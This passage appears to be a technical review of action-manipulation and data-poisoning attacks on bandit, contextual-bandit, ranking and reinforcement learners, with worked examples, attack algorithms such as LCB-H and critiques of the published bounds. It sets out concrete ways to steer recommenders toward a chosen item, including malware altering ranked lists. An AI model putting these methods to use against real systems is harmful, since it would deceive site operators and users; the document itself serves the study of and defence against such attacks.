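For ten arms that last exponent is 71, and (log T)^71 is about 10^86 when T is ten million. The limit is informative only when it is smaller than T, which again requires T to be roughly 10^187 or more. The published theorem is therefore far stronger than the preprint's, but with ten arms neither is informative about a run that could take place. In the three-arm example, the learner recovered as soon as the 56 swaps ran out, so the effect itself does not depend on enormous values of T.

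### What it costs to raise the worst arm

Between a logarithmic number of swaps, which fails, and a fixed share of all rounds, there is room for an attacker who swaps the target's plays at a rate that falls as T grows. Suppose, in the three-arm example, that the attacker plays A in a small share f of the rounds in which the learner chooses C, and plays C whenever the learner chooses A or B. The learner's average for C rises to 0.2 + 0.6f, while its averages for A and B settle at 0.2. By the rough count, the learner drops A and B after about 9σ² log T / (0.6f)² tries each. The total number of swaps is then about

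f·T + 2 · 9σ² log T / (0.6f)².

A larger f increases the number of swaps on plays of C and reduces the number on plays of A and B. For a million rounds, the total is smallest at f ≈ 0.024, or about one choice of C in every 42. The attacker then makes about 24,000 swaps on plays of C and 12,000 on plays of A and B, for a total of 36,000, or 3.6% of the rounds. The same rough count gives 14 swaps when B is the target. In the ten-arm setting with ten million rounds, targeting the worst arm would take about 222,000 swaps, compared with fewer than 1,200 for the arm just above it.

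The smallest total number of swaps grows like T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3). Liu and Lai find the same growth in their Proposition 1, a lower bound on the number of swaps in an oracle attack that sometimes plays the best arm in place of the target. They print the power of the logarithm as 2/3, but their formula gives 1/3. The proposition applies only to runs of more than about 7 × 10^12 rounds for ten arms and δ = 0.05. They note that the attacker must swap a number of the target's plays proportional to T to keep the number of non-target choices logarithmic, and they conclude that no attack is effective when the target is the worst arm.

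That conclusion is too strong if an attack counts as successful when its number of swaps and its loss both grow more slowly than T. The rate T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3) does grow more slowly than T, so over a long enough run an attacker can get UCB to favor the worst arm while swapping a share of its choices that shrinks toward zero.

The argument from the learner's regret guarantee extends this beyond UCB. Let D be the difference between the best and worst means, and let R(T) be an upper bound on the learner's regret that holds for any gaps between the means. If the attacker plays the best arm in a random share f of the target's rounds, the target's apparent lead is fD. The learner then makes at most R(T) / (fD) non-target choices, and the attacker makes at most f·T + R(T) / (fD) swaps. Choosing f to minimize this bound gives 2√(T · R(T) / D), which is sublinear whenever R(T) is.

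*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for a closely related attack, in which the attacker adds fake records, such as invented reviews, to the data that a bandit algorithm starts from. Each fake reward has to lie in the valid range, for example between one and five stars. The attacker does not swap anything, but it faces the same obstacle, because it cannot push a competitor's average below the lowest valid reward.

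For a target at that floor, Zeng and colleagues prove that the minimum number of fake records needed to attack UCB is of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). Two thirds of them make the target look better and one third make its competitors look worse, the same split as the 24,000 and 12,000 swaps in the three-arm example. The leading term matches the rough count, with the width of the reward range in place of D. For targets well above the floor, the number needed is only of order K log T. They also show that a sublinear number of fake records is enough against a broad class of other learners.

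The attack was tested on film ratings, with four stars or more counted as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, which had only 11 good ratings out of 669, so its mean reward was 0.016, close to the minimum of 0. With ten films and a million rounds, an attack that only made the competitors look worse left the learner choosing other films in nearly half of the rounds. The rough count explains why. At σ = 0.5, the noise level in the test, UCB would need about 115,000 tries of each competitor to detect so small a lead, so the nine competitors would take more than a million rounds. When the attacker also made *Glitter* look better, the learner chose it in every round after deployment.

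The same thing should happen with swaps. As the target's lead over the worst arm shrinks, the number of swaps the ordinary attack needs grows as the inverse square of the lead, and at some point the attacker needs fewer swaps if it also swaps some of the target's own plays. In the ten-arm setting, a rough count puts that point at a lead of about 0.013. An arm with a smaller lead is nearly as bad a target as the worst arm.

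## Attacks on bandits that use context

In the bandits so far, each arm has the same mean reward in every round. In a contextual bandit, the mean rewards depend on the context, a description of the situation that the learner sees before it chooses an arm. On a news site, for example, the context might describe the visitor, and the best headline for one visitor may be the worst for another. Because the worst arm can change from round to round, an attacker that always plays it produces rewards that no longer fit the learner's model. Liu and Lai (2021) addressed this by mixing the worst arm with the target arm.

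### Linear rewards and LinUCB

In a linear contextual bandit, the context in round t is a list of d numbers, xₜ. Each arm i has a fixed list of d numbers, θᵢ, which the learner does not know. The arm's mean reward in that round is ⟨xₜ, θᵢ⟩, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Regret now compares the learner's choice with the best arm for each context.

Suppose a news site describes each visitor by one number z, which runs from −1 for a devoted opera lover to 1 for a devoted football fan. The context is (1, z). The site shows one of four items, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

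| Item | θ | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Top story | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| Restaurant advertisement | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Football report | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.3 + 0.2z |
| Opera review | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.2z |

The attacker works for the restaurant and wants the site to choose the advertisement for everybody.

LinUCB is the version of UCB for this problem. For each arm, it fits an estimate θ̂ᵢ to the recorded rewards by least squares, with a penalty of strength λ that keeps the estimates small. It then chooses the arm with the highest score:

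⟨xₜ, θ̂ᵢ⟩ + βᵢ √(xₜᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ xₜ), where Vᵢ = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ.

The sum runs over the rounds in which the learner chose arm i, and βᵢ grows slowly with the number of those rounds. The square root is large for contexts unlike those in which the learner has already chosen the arm. Suppose λ = 2 and the site has shown the football report to 100 fans at z = 1 and to nobody else. The square root is then 0.1 for another such fan but 1 for an opera lover at z = −1, so the site still has a reason to try the report on opera lovers.

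### Why playing the worst arm no longer suits the attacker

Suppose the attacker plays the worst item for each reader whenever the site chooses the top story, so football fans get the opera review and opera lovers get the football report. The site then records a click rate of 0.3 − 0.2|z| for the top story. This rate peaks at z = 0 and falls on both sides, so no straight line fits it.

The site's estimates now depend on who visits first. If the early visitors are all football fans, the site fits the line 0.3 − 0.2z and predicts that an opera lover at z = −1 will click the top story at a rate of 0.5, when the actual rate under attack is 0.1. If the advertisement's click rate were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the predicted rate would be higher, and the site would go back to showing opera lovers the top story until new data corrected the line.

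The attack might still work, since the site does correct such errors. But LinUCB's guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in the context. Without linearity, it no longer limits how often the learner returns to an arm, so the attacker has no bound on the number of swaps. A reward poisoner can easily avoid this problem by replacing every non-target reward with random noise around zero, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020). This noise fits a linear model whose coefficients are all zero. An attacker limited to swaps has to make the recorded rewards fit a linear model using only rewards that the arms really give.

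### Mixing the target with the worst arm

Liu and Lai's solution uses the target arm, the only arm whose rewards the attacker wants the learner to estimate correctly. The target's mean reward is linear in the context, so any fixed fraction of it is linear too. The attacker therefore makes every other arm's mean reward appear to be 1 − m times the target's in every context.

The number m, the margin, lies between 0 and 1/2. It has to be small enough that the worst arm's mean is never more than 1 − 2m times the target's, which is a stricter form of the condition that the target must not be the worst arm. Write b for the target's mean in the current context and w for the worst arm's. When the learner chooses the target, the attacker lets the choice through. When it chooses any other arm, the attacker plays the target with probability

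p = ((1 − m)·b − w) / (b − w)

and the worst arm otherwise. The learner's average reward is then p·b + (1 − p)·w = (1 − m)·b.

In the example, the worst item's click rate is highest at z = 0, where it is 0.3. That is half the advertisement's 0.6, so the largest possible margin is m = 0.25. For a visitor at z = 0.5, the worst item is the opera review, with a rate of 0.2. The attacker plays the advertisement with probability (0.45 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.625, and the average is 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.45. For other visitors the probability changes and the average stays the same:

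| Visitor | Worst click rate | Probability of playing the advertisement | Recorded click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| z = ±0.5 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| z = ±1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

The site's records now match an ordinary linear bandit in which every user gives the advertisement a reward of 0.6 and each of the other three items 0.45. LinUCB's estimate for every non-target arm approaches (1 − m) times the target's vector.

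The probability p lies between 1/2 and 1 − m, so the attacker plays the arm it is promoting at least half the time. A white-box attacker could do better by aiming for 1 − 2m instead of 1 − m. Every non-target item in the example would then appear to get 0.3, and the advertisement's apparent lead would double from 0.15 to 0.3. The more cautious level of 1 − m helps when the attacker has to estimate the means, because it keeps both arms in regular use.

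Mixing can leave a trace that plain swapping does not. The trace is absent when the rewards are clicks, since a mixture of clicks at rates of 0.6 and 0.2 that averages 0.45 looks exactly like clicks at a rate of 0.45. If the rewards were ratings with little noise, they would form one cluster near 0.6 and another near 0.2. A learner that checked the spread of its rewards as well as their average could detect this.

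The bound from the learner's regret guarantee also applies here if the attacker is white-box. The target's apparent lead is at least mγ, where γ is its smallest mean reward in any context, so the learner is expected to make at most R(T) / (mγ) non-target choices. This requires the regret guarantee to hold despite the extra randomness that the mixing adds to the rewards.

### When the attacker has to estimate the means

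A black-box attacker does not know the arms' vectors. It keeps its own estimate of each one and, without needing to know which algorithm the learner runs, proceeds as follows:

1. If the learner chooses the target, the attacker lets it through.
2. Otherwise, the attacker computes a lower confidence bound for each non-target arm in the current context and takes the arm with the smallest one as its suspect for the worst arm.
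3. It puts its estimates for the target and the suspect into the formula for p. If the result is below 1/2 or above 1 − m, it uses the nearer of these two limits.
4. It plays the target with probability p and the suspect otherwise.
5. It updates its estimates for both arms.

Step 5 uses importance weighting, a standard way to learn from randomized choices. If the attacker played the target and received reward r, it records r/p for the target and 0 for the suspect. If it played the suspect, it records r/(1 − p) for the suspect and 0 for the target. A single entry can be far from the arm's mean reward, but the entries are correct on average. For example, with p = 0.625 and a mean reward of 0.6, the target's entries average 0.625 × (0.6 / 0.625) = 0.6. Each swap decision yields a data point for both arms, which helps because a successful attack leaves few non-target choices to learn from.

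The limits in step 3 keep the weights at or below 2 for the target and 1/m for a suspect. Without them, dividing by a tiny probability would produce huge entries. The limits also handle invalid probabilities that result from poor early estimates. With m = 0.25, for example, estimates of 0.3 for the target and 0.4 for the suspect would give a value of 1.75, which the attacker replaces with 0.75.

This attack requires knowing m or a lower bound on it, although Liu and Lai describe the attacker as having no prior information about the arms. The attacker must therefore know how much worse the worst arm is than the target in every context that can occur. An underestimate is safe but increases the proved bound on the number of swaps. That bound grows as 1/m² for the white-box attack and roughly as 1/m⁴ for the black-box attack, so halving the margin makes the black-box bound about sixteen times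 larger.

### What the theorems promise in a million rounds

The abstract states that the attacks need only "logarithm cost", but the theorems give weaker rates. Against LinUCB, the proved bound on the number of swaps is of order log² T for the white-box attack and log³ T for the black-box attack.

The white-box proof follows the same pattern as the one for UCB. With high probability, LinUCB chooses a non-target arm only if that arm's score reaches the target's true mean, but the arm's estimate is near 1 − m times that mean. The arm's bonus and the error in its estimate must therefore make up a difference of at least mγ each time. Write Λ for log(1 + TL²/(dλ)), where L is the greatest length of a context vector. Over N choices of the arm, these allowances add up to at most W√(2dNΛ), where W is a width that grows with the square root of log T. Hence

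N·mγ ≤ W√(2dNΛ), or N ≤ 2dΛW² / (mγ)².

Multiplying by the K − 1 non-target arms gives the bound on the number of swaps. Λ and W² both grow with log T, which is where log² T comes from. The width is

W = 2ω + LS√(½ log(2KT/δ)), with ω = S√λ + σ√(2 log(K/δ) + dΛ),

where S is the greatest length of an arm's vector. The last term of W allows for the randomness of the mixing.

Liu and Lai tested their attacks in runs of a million rounds with ten arms. For their synthetic data, d = 6, λ = 2, δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and L = S = √2, and the attacks used m = 0.2. In these data γ is at most 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible bound. Λ and W are both about 12, so the bound is about 518,000 choices of each non-target arm, or 4.7 million swaps in all, which is more than four times the number of rounds.

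The black-box bound, about 4.7 trillion swaps, is about a million times larger than the white-box bound because its proof must allow for errors in the attacker's estimates as well as the learner's. The white-box bound drops below the number of rounds only after about six million rounds, and the black-box bound only after about 50 trillion. The theorems therefore show how the number of swaps grows in very long runs, but they give no useful guarantee for a run of a million rounds, where the evidence is Liu and Lai's measurements.

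### Three learners and three datasets

The experiments included LinUCB, LinTS and an ε-greedy learner. LinTS draws a random vector for each arm from the range its data make plausible, then chooses the arm that looks best under these draws. The ε-greedy learner usually chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward and occasionally picks one at random.

One of the three datasets is synthetic. The other two come from real ratings: 10 jokes rated by 38,432 users of the Jester website, and 10 films rated by 7,344 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Liu and Lai reduced each user, joke and film to six numbers, picked a random user as the context in each round, and added noise to the rewards. The table gives the number of rounds, out of a million, in which the learner chose the target, averaged over ten runs.

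| Learner | Data | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Synthetic | 2,125 | 982,123 | 973,379 |
| ε-greedy | Jester | 5,909 | 971,651 | 939,090 |
| ε-greedy | MovieLens | 3,274 | 980,066 | 935,294 |
| LinUCB | Synthetic | 8,681 | 981,019 | 916,141 |
| LinUCB | Jester | 16,927 | 911,677 | 875,285 |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 13,303 | 969,119 | 887,373 |
| LinTS | Synthetic | 5,047 | 981,113 | 918,404 |
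| LinTS | Jester | 18,038 | 908,488 | 862,557 |
| LinTS | MovieLens | 9,759 | 956,821 | 825,035 |

The table also gives an upper limit on the number of swaps, which cannot exceed the number of non-target choices. Under the black-box attack on the synthetic data, LinUCB chose other arms in 83,859 rounds, or 8.4% of the run. This is far below the bound of 4.7 trillion, but far above the 0.3% of rounds that the LCB attack needed at most against ordinary UCB in a run ten times as long. The white-box attacker needed at most 18,981 swaps, so not knowing the vectors raised the limit by a factor of about four, compared with a factor of a million in the theorems.

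The ε-greedy learner was the easiest to steer in every column and chose the target least often without an attack. This fits the earlier point that better learners can be steered with fewer swaps. LinTS on the film data resisted steering most, choosing arms other than the target in about 175,000 rounds under the black-box attack.

These results do not depend on the margin condition holding exactly. In the journal version, *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2023) point out that with m = 0.2 the target may have been the worst arm in some rounds. When they varied how often this happened, the number of swaps rose in proportion. In the experiments with real ratings, the rewards came from the six-number descriptions and were therefore linear in the context by construction, so these experiments do not show how the mixing works when the learner's linear model is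 only an approximation.

The attack also requires positive mean rewards, since a fraction of a negative number is larger than the number itself. An attacker facing negative rewards can add a constant to every reward in its own calculations. Liu and Lai tried this by adding 3 to rewards between −1 and 1, and the attack made at most about 150,000 swaps against each of the three learners.

### Other models of the reward

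The journal version extends the attack to generalized linear models, in which the mean reward is a fixed function of ⟨xₜ, θᵢ⟩, such as one that turns any number into a click probability between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai also bound the number of swaps against UCB-GLM, a learner designed for these models.

They leave open a different kind of linear bandit, in which all the arms share a single unknown vector and each arm has its own description. In this setting, an attacker may be unable to make the learner prefer some targets. For example, if the target's description is exactly halfway between those of two other arms, the learner's prediction for the target is always the average of its predictions for the other two, so the target can never look better than both. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang et al., 2022) characterizes which sets of descriptions allow a reward-poisoning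 attack. The halfway example holds for any vector the learner estimates, so it also applies to an attacker that swaps arms.

Recent work on contextual bandits has turned to another kind of attack, which changes the context the learner sees. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) does this to learners that use neural networks. Liu and Lai's is the only action-swapping attack on linear contextual bandits listed in the survey of earlier attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

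### Swaps in ranked lists

Search engines and online shops usually show a ranked list instead of a single item, and learn from clicks which items to put at the top. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) adapts action-manipulation attacks to this setting under the name "list poisoning". In each round, the ranking algorithm chooses and orders k of L items. The attacker changes the list before the user sees it, and the algorithm credits the clicks to the list it chose. The attack cost is the number of replaced positions, up to k per round. The attacker wants the algorithm to put the target item first in nearly every round.

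Before learning starts, this attacker uploads 2k − 1 items that are less attractive than any real one, so it does not have to search for the worst item. The k − 1 most attractive of these are fillers, and the other k are duds. The attacker leaves the target and the fillers in place, and replaces any other item in position j with dud j. For example, if k = 5 and the ranker proposes a real item, the target, another real item, a filler and a third real item, the attacker makes three replacements and the user sees dud 1, the target, dud 3, the filler and dud 5.

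Every real item other than the target now looks as unattractive as the duds. According to the recorded feedback, the best list is the target followed by the fillers, so a ranker with sublinear regret must learn to show it. The attacker doesn't need to know how attractive its uploads are, only which are fillers and which are duds. Even the least attractive real item can be the target, because the uploads are less attractive still.

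This attack needs no mixing because the general click model allows the chance of a click to be any fixed function of the list, the item and its position. The attacker's replacements depend only on the ranker's list, so the clicks that the ranker records still follow some model of this kind. As before, the regret guarantee then bounds the number of replacements. In each round that calls for a replacement, the ranker loses at least some minimum number of expected clicks, Δ_min, so the attacker makes at most k·R(T) / Δ_min replacements.

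Wang and colleagues prove that CascadeUCB1, a ranker built on UCB, puts the target first in all but O(log T) rounds, though the constants are large. With 50 real items, k = 5 and a target that leads every competitor by 0.5 in attractiveness, their bound allows about 260,000 rounds in a million where the target is not first.

Simulations tested the attack against five rankers, with 50 items and lists of five. The attack put the target first in nearly every round against all five, and its total cost grew more slowly than the number of rounds. When users looked at each position with a fixed probability, TopRank accepted the target as the best item after about 500 rounds, while BatchRank needed about 60,000. The attack does nothing to separate the target from the attacker's fillers, so the ranker has to learn the difference from real clicks, which takes longer when the fillers are nearly as attractive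 as the target.

Wang and colleagues suggest that malware in a browser extension could carry out the attack by altering the page on the user's computer. But the extension would affect only the people who installed it, while the theorem assumes the attacker can change every list. A successful attack would also be hard to hide from the site's owner, because users would keep seeing the target above four items that hardly anyone wants to click.

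An attacker can also change the clicks instead of the list, but this can backfire. In the cascade model, users read from the top and stop at the first item they click. If the attacker deletes that click, the ranker counts every item below it as seen and rejected, including the target if it was there. When the attacker changes the list, the clicks come from real users and so always fit how users behave. Attacks on clicks can still work if the attacker takes the click model into account. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) designs such attacks for rankers based on UCB. It also gives a general strategy that works against any ranker, with total changes to the clicks that grow sublinearly over time.

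## Attacks on reinforcement learning agents with finitely many actions

In the bandit and ranked-list settings covered so far, a swap affects only the feedback from one round. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the next state and therefore the rewards the learner can still collect in the episode.

Suppose a learner controls a delivery van, and each episode has two steps. The learner chooses a road at the depot, then a speed on that road. An attacker who can alter these commands wants the van to take the ring road at medium speed, which is the target policy. The table gives the Q-values under this policy.

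| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Motorway | 0.3 | Open road | 0.9 |
| Depot | Ring road (target) | 0.2 | Open road | 0.8 |
| Depot | Town centre | 0.4 | Traffic jam | 0.7 |
| Open road | Fast | 0.9 | End | 0.9 |
| Open road | Medium (target) | 0.6 | End | 0.6 |
| Open road | Slow | 0.2 | End | 0.2 |
| Traffic jam | Fast | 0.4 | End | 0.4 |
| Traffic jam | Medium (target) | 0.3 | End | 0.3 |
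| Traffic jam | Slow | 0.1 | End | 0.1 |

The best policy is to take the motorway and drive fast, which earns 1.2 per episode. The target policy earns 0.8.

The town centre gives the highest immediate reward, 0.4, but it leads into a traffic jam, where the target policy earns only 0.3, so it is the worst road over the whole episode. An attacker who compared only immediate rewards, as in a bandit, would use the motorway as the substitute, because its immediate reward is 0.3. The learner would then see a total of 0.9 for every road except the ring road, which is worth 0.8, and would not settle on the ring road. If the attacker uses the town centre instead, the learner concludes that the motorway leads into a jam and is worth 0.7.

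### The exchange attack

A white-box attacker can also use the exchange attack here for any target policy. In every state, the attacker exchanges the best action and the target action, as it did with two arms in the bandit, and leaves all other actions unchanged. If the best policy is unique, any learner with sublinear regret will therefore learn the target policy.

The drawbacks are the same as in the bandit. Once the learner has settled on the ring road at medium speed, the attacker has to swap both choices in nearly every episode, so the cost can be of order T. The van actually drives fast on the motorway and still earns 1.2 per episode. Liu and Lai conclude that an attacker who wants a low cost and a real effect on the rewards must not change the target's own choices.

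### The α-portion attack

In the α-portion attack, the attacker leaves the learner's action unchanged if it is the target action. Otherwise, the attacker plays the target action with probability 1 − α and the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value under the target policy, with probability α. With α = 1, this is the oracle attack from the bandit setting.

The attack requires that the target policy is nowhere the worst choice. Write V†(s) for the value of the target policy in state s at a given step, and Q†(s, a) for the Q-value of action a there. The condition is

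V†(s) > minₐ Q†(s, a) for every state s and every step.

Liu and Lai summarize this condition as the target not being the worst policy, but it is stricter than that. A policy that is excellent overall violates it by picking the worst action in one state at one step. Every policy violates it if the environment has a state where all actions have the same result. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-state environment that violates the condition to prove that action swaps alone cannot always succeed.

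The smallest gap, Δ_min, is the target's smallest lead over the worst action across all states and steps. For the van, the leads are 0.1 at the depot, 0.4 on the open road and 0.2 in the jam, so Δ_min is 0.1.

The proof that the target policy looks best to the learner works backwards from the end of the episode. Under the attack with α = 1/2, driving fast or slowly on the open road appears to earn 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2, so medium speed, which earns 0.6, looks best. In the jam, medium speed earns 0.3 and the other speeds appear to earn 0.2. The open road is therefore worth 0.6 to the learner and the jam 0.3, which is what the target policy earns there. At the depot, the ring road is worth 0.8, while the motorway and the town centre both appear to be worth 0.75, the average of 0.8 and 0.7. With longer episodes, the same argument carries over from each step to the one before it.

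The learner's regret guarantee then limits the number of swaps, as it did for bandits. In the environment that the learner sees, a non-target choice lowers the expected total reward by α times the gap in that state and step. Added up over the steps of an episode, these expected reductions equal the difference in value between the target policy and the learner's policy, which is the learner's regret in that episode. Since no gap is smaller than Δ_min,

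expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ R(T) / (α · Δ_min),

where R(T) is again the upper limit on the regret. Liu and Lai also prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual loss stays below the same expression with R(T) replaced by R(T) + 2H²√(R(T) · log(1/δ)).

A white-box attacker should choose α = 1, since any smaller value only shrinks the gaps the learner observes. A smaller α is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the Q-values.

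### The LCB-H attack

The black-box version, LCB-H, has to find the worst action from the states, actions and rewards it observes. In a bandit, each reward from an arm directly samples that arm's mean. A Q-value under the target policy also includes the rewards from following that policy for the rest of the episode, which the learner rarely does at first. The attacker therefore often replaces the learner's action with the target action, and corrects its estimates for the times when it does not.

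The attacker keeps a Q-value estimate and a lower confidence bound for each action in each state at each step. All the bounds start at minus infinity, which ensures that the attacker tries every non-target action at least once wherever it gets the opportunity. The attack then runs as follows:

1. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker lets it through and gives the step a weight of 1.
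2. Otherwise, with probability 1/H, the attacker plays the non-target action with the smallest lower confidence bound and gives the step a weight of 0.
3. With the remaining probability, 1 − 1/H, it plays the target action and gives the step a weight of H/(H − 1).
4. After the episode, the attacker goes back through the steps from last to first. For each step, it adds up the rewards that came later and multiplies the sum by the weights of all the later steps. Adding the step's own reward gives one sample of the played action's Q-value.
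5. It averages this sample with the earlier ones for the same state, action and step. For an action with N samples at step h, the new lower confidence bound is that average minus (e(H − h) + 1) · √(2 log(2SAT/δ) / N).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and e ≈ 2.718. The weighting is a form of importance weighting, which the attacker of contextual bandits used to learn from its own random choices. Step 4 leaves out the weight of the current step because a Q-value is defined for an action that has already been taken, so only the later steps need weighting to match the target policy.

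For the van, H = 2, so the attacker plays the target action after half of the non-target choices. Suppose the learner chooses the motorway and the attacker plays its suspect, the town centre. The van earns 0.4 and gets stuck in the jam, where the learner chooses to drive fast. If the attacker plays medium speed, the reward is 0.3 with a weight of 2, and the sample for the town centre is 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. If it plays slow instead, the weight is 0 and the sample is 0.4. The two cases are equally likely, so the samples average 0.7, the correct Q-value.

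Liu and Lai chose α = 1/H because it keeps the weights small. With a general α, each non-target choice that the attacker turns into the target action contributes a factor of 1/(1 − α), and up to H − 1 such factors can multiply. For H = 10 and α = 1/10, the weight is at most (10/9)⁹, or about 2.6, and it stays below e for longer episodes. With α = 1/2 it could reach 2⁹ = 512. The confidence margin would be about 200 times wider, and the attacker would need roughly 40,000 times as many samples to tell two actions apart. With α = 1, the attacker would never play the target action in place of another, so an episode would give no information about the target policy's rewards unless the learner followed that policy by itself.

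The disadvantage is that the gaps the learner sees also shrink to a tenth of their size for H = 10, so the learner takes longer to stop choosing the other actions.

*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends LCB-H to continuous actions and compares it with four other earlier attacks. Of the five, only LCB-H both has a proven limit on its attack cost and requires no knowledge of the environment or the learner's algorithm. The attacker still needs to know the range of the rewards, the episode length and, to set its margins, roughly how long the run will last. It also cannot check in advance that its target is never the worst choice.

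### Theorem 2 and dynamic regret

The main guarantee for LCB-H is Theorem 2. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the loss is at most

(H / Δ_min) · (R(T) + 2H²√(R(T) · log(1/δ))) + 307 · S·A·H⁴ · log(2SAT/δ) / Δ_min²,

and the cost is no larger than the loss. The expression before the plus sign is the white-box bound with α = 1/H. The rest is the price of searching for the worst action, and it grows only with log T.

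But R(T) now has to limit the learner's dynamic regret, the stricter measure that came up with the bandit proof:

dynamic regret = Σₖ (best possible value in episode k − value of the learner's policy in episode k).

As in the bandit attack, the substitute action can change while the attacker is still searching, so choosing the motorway may lead to the town centre in one episode and somewhere else in another. Theorem 2 assumes that the learner's dynamic regret is sublinear despite these changes.

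This is a strong assumption. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a standard algorithm for fixed environments may have regret that grows in proportion to T when the environment changes. It also proves that any learner's worst-case dynamic regret is at least of order (S·A·V)^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the rewards and transition probabilities over the run. This lower bound grows in proportion to T if V does, so no learner can do well against arbitrary change. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every regret guarantee for a changing environment needs an assumption about how often the environment changes and by how much.

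If one action is clearly the worst, LCB-H itself changes the environment only a limited number of times. The environment the learner sees in a given state changes only when the attacker changes its guess of the worst action there. Each change is to or from a wrong guess, and the attacker plays wrongly guessed actions only a number of times that grows with log T, so V grows no faster than log T.

Mao and colleagues designed RestartQ-UCB, a learner for changing environments. It discards its records at set intervals, and its dynamic regret is at most of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), leaving out the other factors. If this guarantee also covers changes that respond to the learner's choices, as an attacker's do, RestartQ-UCB meets the assumption of Theorem 2. However, attacking it may take many more swaps than a logarithmic number, because after each restart it retries actions it had given up.

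Most popular learning algorithms have no dynamic regret guarantee, so Theorem 2 does not directly apply to them. Liu and Lai covered one of these algorithms with a separate proof.

### Theorem 3 and the UCB-H learner

The learner is UCB-H, which Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* It keeps a table of estimated Q-values for every state, action and step, which start high, and always chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each choice, it adds the reward, the estimated value of the next state and a bonus of the form c√(H³ log(2SAT/δ) / t), where t is the number of times it has made this choice. It then moves the old estimate a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way towards this sum, so recent samples count for more than in a plain average.

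Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the cost and loss of LCB-H against UCB-H are at most of order

H⁵ log(2H/δ) + S·A·H⁴ / Δ_min + S·A·H¹⁰ · log(2SAT/δ) / Δ_min².

This is logarithmic in T and needs no assumption about dynamic regret. The proof resembles the one for UCB, with Q-values in place of mean rewards.

Part of the very large factor H¹⁰ probably comes from the method of proof. The attacker plays a suspect after only 1/H of the non-target choices. The learner's uneven averaging can give some samples up to 1 + 1/H times the normal weight, and the proof allows for all this extra weight falling on the samples in which the attacker played the target. Those samples then take up (1 − 1/H)(1 + 1/H) = 1 − 1/H² of the total weight. That leaves only 1/H² for the samples in which the attacker played a suspect, which raises the bound by a factor of H².

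A comparison with the white-box attack supports this. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) proves a sharper regret bound for UCB-H in a fixed environment, in which each suboptimal action contributes about H⁵ log(SAT) divided by its gap. Under a white-box attack with α = 1/H, every gap is at least Δ_min/H, so the regret is at most of order S·A·H⁷ log(SAT) / Δ_min. Dividing by αΔ_min gives a loss of at most order S·A·H⁸ log(SAT) / Δ_min², a factor of H² smaller than the bound in Theorem 3.

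### A billion episodes on a ring of ten states

Liu and Lai tested the attack in an environment with ten states arranged in a ring. The learner's five actions are to stay where it is or move one or two places to the left or right. The move works as intended with a probability between 0.5 and 1 that depends on the state and the action. Otherwise the learner lands at random on one of the five places within reach, including its own. Each reward is 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8. The target policy is random, except that it avoids the worst actions. Each run lasted a billion ten-step episodes and took about twenty hours on one processor core.

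Liu and Lai attacked three learners, UCB-H, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH, each with LCB-H and with the white-box attack at α = 1/H. UCB-B is a variant of UCB-H whose bonus also accounts for how much the observed values vary. UCBVI-CH instead estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them.

The cost and loss of both attacks grew in proportion to log T against all three learners. Both quantities were about H/Δ_min times the learner's regret without an attack, as the first part of Theorem 2 suggests. LCB-H did nearly as well as the white-box attack without knowing the environment, and it worked on learners for which nobody had proved a bound on dynamic regret.

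The experiment supports the attack better than Theorem 2 does, because for this run the theorem guarantees nothing. At the last step of an episode, an action's Q-value is just its mean reward. The means lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the smallest gap is at most 0.6. With S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the search term alone is then at least

307 × 10 × 5 × 10⁴ × 30.6 / 0.36 ≈ 13 billion,

which is more than the ten billion steps of the run. A larger δ doesn't help. Even at δ = 0.25, where the theorem's probability of 1 − 4δ has dropped to zero, the term is about 12 billion.

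The true figure is probably much higher. Adjacent mean rewards differ by 0.15, and with random targets in ten states, at least one target is very likely to be only one level above the worst action. A gap of 0.15 raises the search term to about 210 billion. Even for a gap of 0.6, the main term of Theorem 3 is about 42 trillion without its unstated constant.

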